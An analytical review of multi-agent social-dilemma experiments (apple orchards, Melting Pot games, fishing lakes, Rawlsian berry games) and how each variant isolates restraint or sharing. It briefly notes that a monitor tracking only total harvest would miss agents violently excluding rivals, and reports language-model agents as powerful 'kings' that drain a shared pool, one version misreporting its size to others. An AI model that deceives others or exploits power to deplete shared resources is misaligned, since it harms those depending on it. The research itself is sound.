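A Schelling diagram can also compare restraint with greed. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of social-dilemma games rewritten to run fast on graphics processors, took restrained policies from agents trained on the group's total reward and greedy ones from agents trained on their individual rewards. In an orchard without inner walls, one greedy agent badly hurts everyone because it takes the last apple in patch after patch. When the map has two separate rooms, one greedy agent can't do as much damage, because after stripping one room it still has to find its way into the other.

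But greed isn't a dominant strategy in these diagrams, because an agent does better by holding back when all the others do. Greed is the better choice only once some of the others are greedy. This matches the lake with no known last month, where both restraint and ruin could be stable. It also makes the failure of selfish learners more interesting, because they could have reached a good outcome in which no single agent would gain by switching to the greedy policy.

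### Did trial and error solve the tragedy?

Perolat and colleagues put "solved" in quotation marks, explaining that the agents reduced the number of active harvesters to what the orchard could support. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, likewise attributes the sustainability to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. The agents never agreed on a limit, and the ones that spent time out of play did not choose to.

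Still, the lone agent with a beam did learn restraint. It could have stripped its territory and didn't. Private control is a real remedy that people use too. Territories helped Janssen's students, and Perolat and colleagues point to fisheries where users have divided up the water. But the agent held back because the apples it left were its own, so we learn little about how it would treat a shared resource.

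The paper suggests more broadly that trial and error may be a powerful way to sustain a commons, perhaps without much of the sophistication that people bring to the problem. The NIPS reviewer who questioned the peak of the Schelling diagram also doubted the link to human cognition, because the agents can't bargain. That objection seems right. The experiment shows that an orchard can be kept alive without bargaining, but not that people do it the way these agents did. The agents' method also requires a weapon that works instantly and does no lasting harm.

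Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, who rebuilt the game for a project at AI Safety Camp, object to the remedy. They describe the beam as violence and argue that shooting competitors and fencing off resources would be alarming answers to real scarcity, though they grant that the original researchers meant to describe behaviour, not recommend it. The recovery is a finding about how selfish learners behave, but as a safety result it is closer to a warning, because a monitor that tracked only the stock and the total harvest would have detected no problem.

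### Do the phases recur with other learners?

Later experiments reproduced the collapse much more reliably than the recovery. In *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021), selfish agents soon learned to take every apple in sight and gathered about 200 per episode. Agents trained to care about the group's total learned to alternate between picking and letting apples grow, and gathered more than 800.

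SocialJax uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, in small steps. In the open orchard, PPO agents that each pursued their own reward scored 67, against 420 for agents that shared a common reward. The selfish agents left fewer than one apple on the map on average, while the agents with a common reward left about 24. The map with two single-entrance rooms should have made territory easy to guard, as in 2017, but the selfish agents scored 71 there, against 338 with a common reward.

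Two features of SocialJax make it an imperfect replication. Its apples regrow more slowly. With one apple nearby, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.001, a tenth of the 2017 value, and the chance never exceeds 0.025. In its main training runs, all the agents also share a single neural network, so one agent can't learn to guard a region before the others do, as it could in 2017. The suite does offer separate networks, and it trains at least 50 times faster than the older software used for comparison, so a long run with separate learners and the 2017 regrowth rates would now take fairly little time.

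More training doesn't seem to be enough to teach PPO agents restraint. The five PPO agents in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) settled into overharvesting and kept doing it even after prolonged training. The same paper reports that deep Q-learning behaves differently in the long run but needs many more steps to become stable. That would fit the 2017 result and suggests that the third phase depends on the algorithm.

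Wu's experiment makes this explanation harder to accept. It used ten separate deep Q-learners with a working beam, and averaged the results of ten runs. The average harvest per agent peaked near 67 apples early in training and then fell to about 50. The agents also emptied the orchard earlier, as the average step at which they picked apples fell from about 480 to about 260. Wu reports no recovery, even though training continued beyond episode 5,000, long after the 2017 group had begun to recover. Wu's agents saw only five cells in each direction, which may have made it harder to spot rivals in time to keep them away, but nobody has tested this.

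Dougherty and colleagues got a third result. In their version, also with ten agents, the beam raised the total reward but lowered sustainability, whereas in 2017 both had risen. They describe just three trials, each under different conditions, so chance may have played a part. The 2017 result has a similar weakness, because the caption of the graph showing the three phases doesn't give the number of runs, though a reviewer had asked for it. The 2017 paper also gives two different lengths for the beam (10 and 20 cells) and two for the episode (1,000 and 1,100 steps), so anyone who rebuilds the game has to guess which values produced the recovery.

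Results differ not only between PPO and Q-learning but also between PPO and its older relative, A3C. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared ordinary selfish agents with three methods meant to improve on them. In the apple game, all four did almost equally well under PPO. Under A3C, the selfish agents reached a collective reward of 622 and beat two of the three methods, which scored 495 and 475. Whether a remedy seems to work may therefore depend on the learning algorithm it is used with.

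One possible cause is how much the agents keep experimenting. The 2017 agents kept choosing 10% of their actions at random, and one in eight of those random actions fired the beam. Each agent therefore fired at random about once every 80 steps, or roughly a dozen times per episode, which gave it many chances to learn that it gained when a rival was gone. Agents that stop trying the beam while it still seems useless may never learn this. The explanation is untested, and it can't account for Wu's result unless random actions were much rarer there.

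Even when agents fight, the orchard may not recover. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), one kind of learner with a built-in concern for others collapsed "into beam fights" when trained for twice as long as usual. In 2017, the shooting happened to remove enough harvesters while leaving the rest enough time to pick. Agents that spend most of their time shooting leave apples on the trees and collect very little.

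## What does each change to the game isolate?

The attempts to repeat the 2017 orchard result changed regrowth rates, fields of view and learning algorithms together, so nobody can say which change mattered. We learn more from a variant when the designer changes only one feature and compares how the agents behave. Most published variants, however, change one or two other features along with the one of interest.

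### Patches that die with their last apple

In a continuous orchard, a stripped area can refill from its edges, so the harm done by picking one apple depends on the apples around it. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) makes this harm easier to see with a game called HarvestPatch. Five agents share a 24-by-26 grid for 1,000 steps. The apples grow in separate patches, and an apple can regrow only if another apple remains within three cells. That range covers every apple in the same patch and none in any other. When an agent takes the last apple in a patch, the patch therefore never regrows, however many apples remain elsewhere.

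McKee and colleagues call such a last apple "endangered". A group that never eats one can keep harvesting indefinitely, so a researcher can count destructive acts directly instead of inferring them from a falling stock. Each agent sees seven cells in every direction, so it can see the whole patch before it picks the last apple. Agents that ruin one patch still have the others and a chance to learn from the mistake, whereas one reckless month can ruin the fishing lake for everybody.

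A researcher would need a version of HarvestPatch that is identical except that bare patches slowly refill to isolate the effect of permanent loss. The 2017 orchard game is a poor substitute because a hit from its beam took away no points. In HarvestPatch, the target of a hit loses 50 points, the value of 50 apples, and the shooter loses 1.

### Rooms that agents can guard

DeepMind's test suite Melting Pot contains three versions of the apple game under the name Commons Harvest. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the chance per step that an eaten apple regrows. It is 0.025 with three or more apples within two cells, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. (A paper by Vargas and colleagues in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) misprints the first figure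 as 0.0025, which would make a healthy patch regrow more slowly than one with two apples left.)

An empty cell with one apple nearby takes 1,000 steps on average to grow a new apple, which is as long as a whole episode. Even if that apple is surrounded by twelve empty apple cells, the most that fit within two cells of it, the first new apple takes about 84 steps on average to appear. A patch can therefore be almost useless well before it stops regrowing entirely.

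A lone agent has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over. In a group, each agent has a reason to eat it before somebody else does. The three versions differ in how far an agent can escape that pressure:

- In the open version, sixteen agents share an orchard without defensible rooms.
- In the closed version, the apples are in rooms that a single agent can defend, much like the walled maps of 2017.
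- In the partnership version, defending a room takes two agents, so each has to trust the other to help guard it and to leave enough apples to regrow.

If agents strip a closed room even when alone in it, they probably haven't learned how apples regrow, or they give too little weight to later apples. If they preserve a closed room but strip the open orchard, they can harvest sustainably but don't when others may take what they leave. If they succeed in the closed version but fail in the partnership version, that would suggest trouble with the partner, either over guarding or over how much to pick.

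These comparisons need the same number of agents and equally rich maps, but published runs don't always meet both conditions. Vargas and colleagues used six agents in the closed version and four in the partnership version, so their baseline agents' higher average score in the partnership version (about 28 points, compared with about 19 in the closed version) doesn't show that trusting a partner is easier than guarding a room alone. The versions may also differ in how much information agents have. Leibo and colleagues list the closed and partnership versions as games of near-perfect information and the open version as far from it, in a chart they call only a rough guide.

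The score also reflects both restraint and policing. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) points out that to maximise the group's welfare in Commons Harvest, agents have to spare the last apple on each tree and attack anyone who harvests unsustainably. An agent that always spares the last apple but never attacks may therefore score badly.

### Work that earns nothing

In Clean Up, agents have to work to keep apples growing, whereas in the apple games so far they protect the resource by doing less. Seven agents collect apples in an orchard near a river that steadily fills with pollution. The dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow, and beyond a certain level of pollution they stop growing. (The Melting Pot papers describe growth as "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river, but the rest of their description implies the opposite.) An agent can clean only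 the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean, and it earns nothing for cleaning.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reports that apples in Clean Up grow fastest when two agents clean at the same time. At any moment, the group therefore does best when two agents clean and get nothing while the other five eat. The agents can share equally only if they take turns, whereas in Commons Harvest they can all pick moderately and end up with similar amounts. If the same two agents always clean, the group's total may be excellent while those two get almost nothing.

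An agent that stands still for the whole episode helps the group in Commons Harvest, because it leaves apples to regrow, but it doesn't help in Clean Up. Passivity is easy to mistake for restraint, and testing the same agents in both games is a good way to tell them apart.

Damage in Clean Up is reversible, which weakens the comparison. Agents that let the river fill up can still clean it later, whereas a dead patch in Commons Harvest stays dead. A group that does better in Clean Up may be more willing to work than to hold back, or it may only have benefited from being able to undo damage. McKee and colleagues removed some other differences by pairing HarvestPatch with a five-player version of Clean Up that had the same episode length, field of view and 50-point penalty. These games are better matched than the two Melting Pot games, which have different numbers of players.

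### Agents that want different crops

In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can agree to cooperate and still disagree about what to grow. Sixteen agents share 348 berry plants, which start out as equal numbers of red, green and blue. In the rules that Agapiou and colleagues give, eight agents earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight earn 2 points for a green one. An agent can replant an unripe berry in another colour. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability

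p = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b,

where b is the number of plants of its colour on the map. The berries therefore ripen fastest when every plant has the same colour. With equal thirds, about 0.2 berries ripen per step across the whole map, compared with 0.6 when all the plants match.

The next table shows what this means over an episode of 2,000 steps. The calculations assume that agents eat each berry as soon as it ripens, share the harvest equally and lose no time to planting, and that each agent eats its favourite colour first when there are several.

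| Plants | Points for an agent that prefers red | Points for an agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds, as at the start | 42 | 42 |
| Half red, half green | 76 | 76 |
| All blue | 76 | 76 |
| All red | 151 | 76 |

Every agent gains when the field moves away from the starting mix. Agents that prefer green do no worse with an all-red field than with a half-and-half compromise, because the faster ripening exactly makes up for the less rewarding colour. The conflict is over which side gets the extra 75 points. Agents that insist on equal outcomes could end up with a blue field, which is nobody's favourite and gives the group a third fewer points than an all-red one.

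Agents earn no reward for planting, just as they earn none for cleaning in Clean Up. If the field stays mixed, the agents may have failed to agree on a colour, or each may have left the planting to others. A version in which all sixteen agents prefer the same colour would distinguish between these explanations. The 2021 rules can be read as describing such a version, because one sentence gives every agent 2 points for red. However, the surrounding text says that the agents' tastes differ.

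Agents can also see and punish one another's choices. Planting a berry turns an agent that berry's colour, and eating sometimes turns it white. A hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps removes it for 25 more and takes away 10 of its points. This makes the game useful for studying how a group enforces a norm (a pattern of behaviour that most of its members follow). The game is less useful for studying restraint, because eating a berry doesn't reduce later growth.

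### Moving around or naming a number

In all these games, agents have to see, move and pick before they can cooperate. In Commons Harvest, each agent receives an 88-by-88-pixel image that covers nine rows of cells ahead, one behind and five columns to either side, but no description of the rules. An apple two cells behind an agent affects regrowth but is out of view, so the agent may eat what is now the last apple in a patch because it remembers another one that a rival has since taken.

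*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) lists the narrow view, the raw pixels and the number of agents among the difficulties of the open version, and adds that agents need to remember past encounters to work out one another's motives. The study used a later form of the game with seven agents and six bushes. A stripped orchard is therefore weak evidence of greed until the researcher has ruled out poor perception and memory. Poor navigation can instead make agents look restrained, as it did early in training in the 2017 orchard.

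In some games, agents only name a number, so they don't have to find the resource or remember where it was. In the fishing lake, for example, an agent reads that 80 tonnes are left and answers with a catch. It still has to calculate its sustainable share: half of 80 is 40, and a fifth of 40 is 8. An agent that repeats last month's 10 tonnes is overharvesting, perhaps only because it forgot to recalculate. Researchers can check this by asking the agent separately for the sustainable limit.

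The two formats also differ in how quickly an agent can do damage. An agent on a grid can pick at most one apple per step, so stripping an orchard takes many decisions. In the lake version, a single answer of "100 tonnes" can be enough to empty the lake. Agents on the grid can also react within seconds, guard an area or chase a rival away, while in the lake version everyone chooses at once and then has to wait a month to choose again.

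Reinforcement-learning agents have mostly played games in which they move around a map, while language models have mostly played games in which they choose a number. If one kind of agent seems more cooperative, the game's format may be the reason. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* helps separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the format by putting language-model agents into Commons Harvest, a movement game. Training reinforcement learners on the fishing lake, a number game, would complete the comparison.

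### Setting the difficulty

Five agents each take 15 tonnes of fish a month from a lake that starts with 100 tonnes, which leaves 25 tonnes after the first month. If the fish then double, the lake refills only to 50 tonnes, and the agents empty it in the second month. If the fish quadruple, the lake refills to 100 tonnes, and the agents can take 15 tonnes each indefinitely. They behave identically in both cases, so whether they look reckless or cooperative depends on how fast the fish reproduce.

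Regrowth can also be too slow for anyone to succeed. If the fish multiply by a factor g each month, the sustainable limit for a full lake is 100 × (1 − 1/g) tonnes. Suppose each agent needs at least 2 tonnes a month to stay in business and has a boat that holds 15. Five agents together need 10 tonnes a month, which the lake can sustain only if g is at least 1.11. If g is 4 or more, they can fill their boats every month without harming the stock, so the game tests restraint only when g is between 1.11 and 4.

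Changing the group size has a similar effect. In the next table, the fish double again, so the limit is 50 tonnes, and the boats and minimum needs stay the same.

| Agents | Total they ask for with full boats | Equal share of the limit | Full boats the lake can bear if the rest take 2 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 16.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 150 | 5 | 2 |
| 19 | 285 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 26 | 390 | 1.9 | 0 |

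With three agents, the lake survives whatever they do, so its survival isn't evidence of how they behave. With four to 25 agents, the lake lasts only if some of them hold back. With 26, the lake fails even if everyone takes the bare minimum, because together they need 52 tonnes a month, so a collapse isn't evidence of selfishness.

The number of agents that must hold back also changes within that range. With five agents, the lake can survive three full boats if the other two agents take very little. With 19, every agent has to hold back, because a single full boat is enough to destroy the lake however little the other 18 take.

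A longer game is harder because slight overfishing can take months to use up the fish. The 26 agents run out in the fifth month and the 19 with one full boat in the sixth, so both groups would count as successes in a four-month game.

Adding agents to the same lake reduces each agent's share and also its return on a tonne saved, which falls from 2/5 of a tonne with five agents to 2/10 with ten. To test only the change in return, a researcher can enlarge the lake along with the group. Ten agents sharing a 200-tonne lake have the same sustainable share per agent as five sharing a 100-tonne lake, but each gains half as much from a tonne it saves. To test scarcity alone, the researcher can keep five agents and shrink the lake.

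A researcher can check whether a game is in the useful range by running it with reference agents before testing any others. The game is too easy if the resource survives agents that take all they can. Showing that a game is too hard is more difficult. Melting Pot compares its test agents with one that acts at random and with an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the same test. Agapiou and colleagues found that the exploiter did no better than the random agent in one Clean Up test, where four agents share the river with three that never clean.

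More cooperative agents might pass that test, since Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures in Clean Up and open Commons Harvest to the exploiter's selfishness. On a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the exploiter 1, the best agent that Duque and colleagues trained averaged 1.63 in open Commons Harvest, so the exploiter's score is not a ceiling. The social planner's total gives a better upper limit.

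### The variants side by side

The table includes two variants that make the agents themselves unequal, the capabilities harvest and the allotment harvest.

| Variant | Feature changed | Question it helps to answer | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Separate patches die with their last apple | Do agents spare an apple whose loss is permanent? | The beam imposes a large fine |
| Commons Harvest, open | No rooms to defend | Do agents hold back when others can take what they leave? | Limited view and memory |
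| Commons Harvest, closed | One agent can guard a room | Do agents hold back when they keep what they save? | Guarding takes skill, and agents may have more information |
| Commons Harvest, partnership | Guarding a room takes two agents | Can partners trust each other to guard and to hold back? | The number of agents may differ |
| Clean Up | Apples grow only if agents clean the river | Will agents do unpaid work for the group? | The group can repair earlier damage |
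| Allelopathic Harvest | Agents prefer different colours | Can agents settle on one crop? | Planting is also unpaid work |
| Fishing lake | Agents name a catch instead of moving | Do agents hold back when seeing and moving play no part? | Errors in arithmetic |
| Larger group, same lake | Each agent's sustainable share is smaller | How much scarcity can restraint withstand? | Saving also pays each agent less |
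| Capabilities harvest | Agents differ in which items they are able to pick | Do agents with more options leave items for those with fewer? | Inability to pick can look like restraint |
| Allotment harvest | Each agent picks only in its own plot, and plots differ in yield | How do agents respond to unequal yields? | Agents may protect their own plots out of self-interest |

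## What do the capabilities harvest and the allotment harvest test?

The capabilities harvest and the allotment harvest test whether learning agents will share berries with agents that can reach fewer. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) introduced both games in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*. The rules give some agents better access to food than others, whereas the agents in the 2017 orchard ended up unequal even though they all had the same abilities.

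### Tall agents, short agents and private plots

In both games, four agents are on a grid with 12 berries at random places. At each step, the agents act one after another in random order. An agent can move one cell, eat a berry from its bag, or throw a berry to another agent across the grid. It also collects any berry in its own cell that it can pick. Each agent starts with 5.0 points of health, loses 0.01 per step and gains 0.1 for each berry it eats. It needs at least 0.6 health to throw, and it dies at zero. The episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if all four agents die.

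In the capabilities harvest, the agents move around a grid of 8 by 4 cells. Tall agents can pick only the berries in trees, and short agents only the berries on the ground. In the allotment harvest, the grid is 16 by 4 cells, and each agent can pick only in its own plot. Some plots grow more berries than others. In both games, an agent can get berries it can't pick itself only if another agent throws them to it.

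The designers measure well-being by the number of steps an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries:

well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries in bag) / 0.01.

An agent with 0.7 health and two berries therefore has a well-being of 90. Each berry adds 10 whether the agent has eaten it or still carries it, so eating a berry from the bag leaves well-being unchanged. Throwing a berry moves 10 from the thrower to the receiver.

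### A reward for helping the worst-off

Woodgate and colleagues call their agent RAWL·E, after the philosopher John Rawls. It applies his maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off member of a society as well off as possible. The agent learns by deep Q-learning, like the agents in the 2017 orchard, but its reward has an extra term, a sanction that it applies to its own behaviour without anyone else having to enforce it. After each action, the agent gives itself 0.4 points if the lowest well-being in the group has risen.

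In the paper's formula, the agent receives the matching penalty of 0.4 when the minimum falls, but in the description of the experiment, it receives the penalty when it could have raised the minimum and didn't.

Suppose the agent with a well-being of 90 is tall, and the other three have 60, 50 and 30. If it throws a berry to the worst-off agent, it drops to 80 and the receiver rises to 40, ignoring the small loss of health at each step. This raises the minimum from 30 to 40, so the thrower earns 0.9, made up of the usual 0.5 for throwing and the 0.4 bonus. If it eats the berry instead, it earns 0.8 and the minimum stays at 30. The formula leaves that 0.8 unchanged, while the other description subtracts 0.4 from it. Throwing earns more on that step in both cases. A baseline agent without the bonus earns 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, so eating gives it the higher immediate reward.

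The bonus depends only on the lowest score in the group. Throwing a berry to the agent at 50 would earn no bonus. If two agents were tied at 30, throwing a berry to just one of them would also earn no bonus, because the minimum would still be 30. The bonus doesn't depend on who helped whom, so the worst-off agent can earn it by picking a berry for itself.

The program also records what agents do as if-then rules. A rule counts as a norm once 90% of the agents follow it, which in a group of four means all of them. In one norm that emerged, an agent throws a berry when its health is high, it has a medium number of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low. RAWL·E agents used throwing norms more than baseline agents did, with an average count of 26.6 against 14.6 in the capabilities harvest and 41.9 against 26.3 in the allotment harvest. The paper also reports that these norms had higher "fitness",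 but the plain count is the fairer comparison because fitness multiplies the count by the reward, and the RAWL·E reward includes the bonus.

### Less inequality, about the same survival

Woodgate and colleagues tested each kind of society over 2,000 episodes of each game. The averages below come from the appendix.

| Measure | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E |
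|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Steps until the episode ends | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

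In the allotment harvest, inequality of well-being halved and the lowest well-being rose by about half. In the capabilities harvest, inequality fell by about two-fifths and the lowest well-being rose by about a third. These effects are large by the usual standard, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread. The effects on survival were negligible on that scale, at 0.11 and 0.18. They were still statistically significant, because with 2,000 episodes even a difference of less than one step can be.

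The worst-off agent gained more clearly in well-being than in food. Agents ate more equal amounts in RAWL·E societies, but the increase in berries eaten by the agent that ate least was small and not statistically significant in either game. A berry in the bag counts towards well-being, so a gift can raise the receiver's score before the receiver eats anything.

The paper's summary cites higher berry consumption as evidence that the society as a whole benefited, although that difference wasn't significant either. Total well-being in the allotment harvest is better evidence. It rose by 16%, from 51.50 to 59.80. The text of the published version mistakenly gives the baseline as 20.60, which is the number of berries the RAWL·E society ate, so total well-being appears to have nearly tripled. Throwing alone can't explain the 16% rise, because it only moves well-being from one agent to another.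 The society must also have picked more berries or lost fewer members, and the paper doesn't separate these causes.

More seriously, the printed health settings can't have produced these results. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step still has 4.5 after 50 steps, even if it never eats. No agent could die, so every episode would last 50 steps, and well-being would start at 500 instead of averaging about 10 per agent. The appendix lists other values the researchers tried, but no combination of them would let an agent die before step 50. Both societies presumably ran under the same settings, so the comparison between them may still hold. But we can't tell how scarce food was, so we don't know how much an agent gave up by throwing a berry away. Woodgate and colleagues have published their code, so somebody could check.

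### Berries that can't run out

When an agent eats a berry, a new one appears at a random place, so the berries on the grid and in the agents' bags always add up to 12, however fast the agents eat. Unlike the fishing lake, the berry games have no sustainable limit to exceed.

Under this rule, restraint slows the supply of berries, whereas apples left unpicked in the 2017 orchard help their neighbours regrow. Leaving a berry uneaten delays its replacement, so a group that eats more gets new berries faster. Agents that pick all 12 berries and carry them around can leave the grid bare for a while, but new berries grow once they eat the ones they are carrying.

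These games therefore test sharing under unequal access, and they can't show whether agents would preserve a shared resource. An agent with plenty has to decide whether to give some away, which is more like making a donation than like a fisher leaving fish in the water. An agent might do well on one test and badly on the other, for example by stripping an orchard and sharing the apples, or by keeping its orchard alive for years without sharing any with a starving neighbour.

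In the capabilities harvest, agents can compete for berries. If a tall agent takes a tree berry, the other tall agents can't have it, and another may not appear until someone eats. The allotment harvest removes this rivalry because only the owner of a plot can pick there. The designers assign these plots, whereas the agents in the 2017 orchard had to win their territories with the beam. Even if the plots could be exhausted, their survival would be little evidence of concern for others, because each owner would keep all of its own regrowth.

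The paper doesn't state whether, under the allotment rule, a replacement berry appears in the same plot as the eaten one or anywhere on the grid. If replacements were equally likely to land anywhere, and the plots were the same size, the differences in yield would fade over the episode. Agents in poor plots would then eventually be better off even if nobody threw them anything.

### Comparing the two games

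The bonus made more difference in the allotment harvest, but this doesn't show that agents share more readily across plots than across differences in height, because the two harvests also differ in grid size. The allotment grid has 64 cells and the capabilities grid has 32, with four agents and 12 berries in each. Woodgate and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in the capabilities harvest to its more confined space, where agents must navigate around one another to reach food. The baseline society was also more unequal in the allotment harvest, so the bonus had more inequality to reduce.

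A fairer comparison would use the same grid for both games. The appendix lists 8 by 4 among the grid sizes tried for each game and reports that RAWL·E societies did better across the range of sizes, but it gives no separate figures for those runs.

The comparison between RAWL·E and baseline agents has a different weakness. Both earn 0.5 for throwing a berry, so the baseline agents aren't purely selfish, and the experiment can't show how much agents would share without a reward for it. To stop RAWL·E agents from simply collecting more reward, the designers also lowered their rewards for eating and for finding a berry from 1.0 to 0.8. This is sensible, but it makes throwing more attractive relative to eating, even without the bonus. RAWL·E agents also lose only 0.1 for a failed throw, compared with 0.2 for baseline agents. Some of the extra throwing may therefore come from these changes in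 rewards and penalties rather than from concern for the worst-off. A control group with the same changes but no bonus would show how much of the extra throwing they cause.

The bonus also rewards agents for raising the same quantity that the researchers report. The higher minimum therefore shows that the training worked, but not that agents develop concern for the worst-off by themselves. Success was not guaranteed, because four agents learning at once can easily undermine one another.

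### Separating sharing from restraint

To find out how inequality affects restraint, an experimenter would have to vary access and depletion separately. Depletion is easy to add by making regrowth depend on the berries left nearby, as in the 2017 orchard. Access is harder to vary on its own, because limiting who can pick a berry also reduces how many agents compete for it. If all four agents can reach a tree, each can expect a quarter of what a saved berry produces, but if only two are tall enough to reach it, each of those two can expect half. That gives them a stronger incentive to hold back, which alone might keep the tree alive.

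A cleaner design would use two orchards with two agents each and change only how many berries the orchards hold. With equal access, each orchard would hold six berries, and with unequal access, one would hold nine and the other three.

| | New berries appear whatever the agents do | Regrowth depends on the berries left |
|---|---|---|
| **Six berries in each orchard** | Can the agents find and eat berries? | Do they hold back? |
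| **Nine in one, three in the other** | Do richer agents share? | Do they hold back and share? |

All four versions should use the same grid, and throwing should earn nothing. The experimenter would measure the effect of inequality on restraint by comparing the orchards' survival in the two versions where the berries can run out. A small orchard may be more fragile simply because it is small, so the experimenter would also need a version with three berries in each orchard.

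The version with unequal orchards that can run out would be the most interesting, because sharing might protect the resource. An agent in the poor orchard that receives a berry from the rich one can leave its own last berries unpicked. But a richer agent that gives berries away may pick more to replace them and deplete its own orchard. The existing berry games can't show either effect.

### Several moral principles at once

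Maximin is only one idea of fairness. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, combined it with others in an agent called PriENE. Its ordinary reward stands for egoism, the pursuit of the agent's own good. Three further principles each judge whether an action made things better, worse or no different:

- Utilitarianism looks at the group's total well-being.
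- Maximin looks at the lowest well-being.
- Egalitarianism adds up how far each agent is from the group's average.

The agent averages the three judgements and adds the result to its reward. In the earlier example, with scores of 90, 60, 50 and 30, a throw from the richest agent to the poorest leaves the total unchanged, raises the minimum and reduces the distance from the average. If better counts as 1 and worse as −1, the three judgements are 0, 1 and 1, which average about 0.67. If the richest agent picks another berry for itself, the total rises, the minimum stays the same and the distance from the average grows, so the judgements average 0. If the poorest agent picks that berry, all three judgements are 1.

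Woodgate and Ajmeri compared five kinds of society in a new game, the colours harvest, over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. Each agent in the game can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others.

| Society | Total berries | Fewest berries | Most berries | Steps until the episode ends | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 69.12 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 95.08 | 0.43 |
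| Utilitarianism | 77.14 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 100.55 | 0.48 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 106.20 | 0.42 |
| Egalitarianism | 65.82 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 94.83 | 0.38 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 106.85 | 0.37 |

PriENE did not have the worst result on any measure. It came close to the highest total while keeping inequality as low as egalitarianism did. Egalitarian agents did best for the worst-off, but their society collected the fewest berries.

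Maximin agents, which try to raise the minimum, left the worst-off agent with 2.09 berries, practically the same as the 2.06 it had among egoists. In the earlier experiment, RAWL·E also didn't significantly increase the fewest berries eaten, so maximin has done little for the worst-off agent's food in three games. This may be because a single gift often can't raise the minimum when several agents are badly off, whereas a gift to any of them can improve the egalitarian measure. Nobody has tested this explanation.

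Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary and give no measure of spread, so a difference as small as that between 0.37 and 0.38 may be due to chance. None of the societies was close to equal. Even with PriENE, the best-off agent collected about twelve times as many berries as the worst-off. The definition of the group is also awkward because it counts only living agents. Read literally, this means the minimum rises when the worst-off agent dies.

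Agents in all three berry games can give food away but can't take it from one another's bags. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of her doctoral research, Woodgate (2025) describes the berry scenarios as abstracted and lists differences in power among the open questions.

### A boss, a king and a pool that can collapse

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied unequal power among language-model agents, using a resource that can run out. Four copies of the same model draw on a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles by the next round, up to $120, but if they leave less than $12 the pool is gone for good. Borah compared four sets of rules:

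- With equal power, all four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- A boss chooses last, after seeing what the three workers took, but has the same $30 limit.
- A king also chooses last and can take everything that the three peasants left.
- A misreporting king first announces the size of the pool to the peasants, who can't see it themselves.

The table shows the survival rate over five runs for six of the eleven models.

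| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a misreporting king. Five runs per model is too few to rank models that differ by one or two collapses, but a fall from five survivals to none is hard to attribute to chance. A newer model wasn't necessarily safer. Under a king, the pool survived every run with GPT-4o, from 2024, and none with GPT-5, from 2025.

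When Borah reran the king game for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral labels instead of "king" and "peasant", the results barely changed. At least for these two models, the collapse or its absence seems to come from the rules, rather than from the names prompting the models to act out a familiar story.

A pool can survive even when the agents treat one another unfairly. The GPT-5 boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable limit in every round, while the GPT-5 workers did so in only about 8% of their decisions. The pool survived because the workers took less to offset the boss's larger share. If the boss takes $30 from a full pool, the workers can keep the pool full by taking $9 each, although an equal share would be $15.

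Unlike in the fishing lake, agents also earn money from what is left in the pool. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave. An agent that takes $3 more gains $1 and loses $0.75, but each of the other three also loses $0.75. The group would earn the most by never taking anything.

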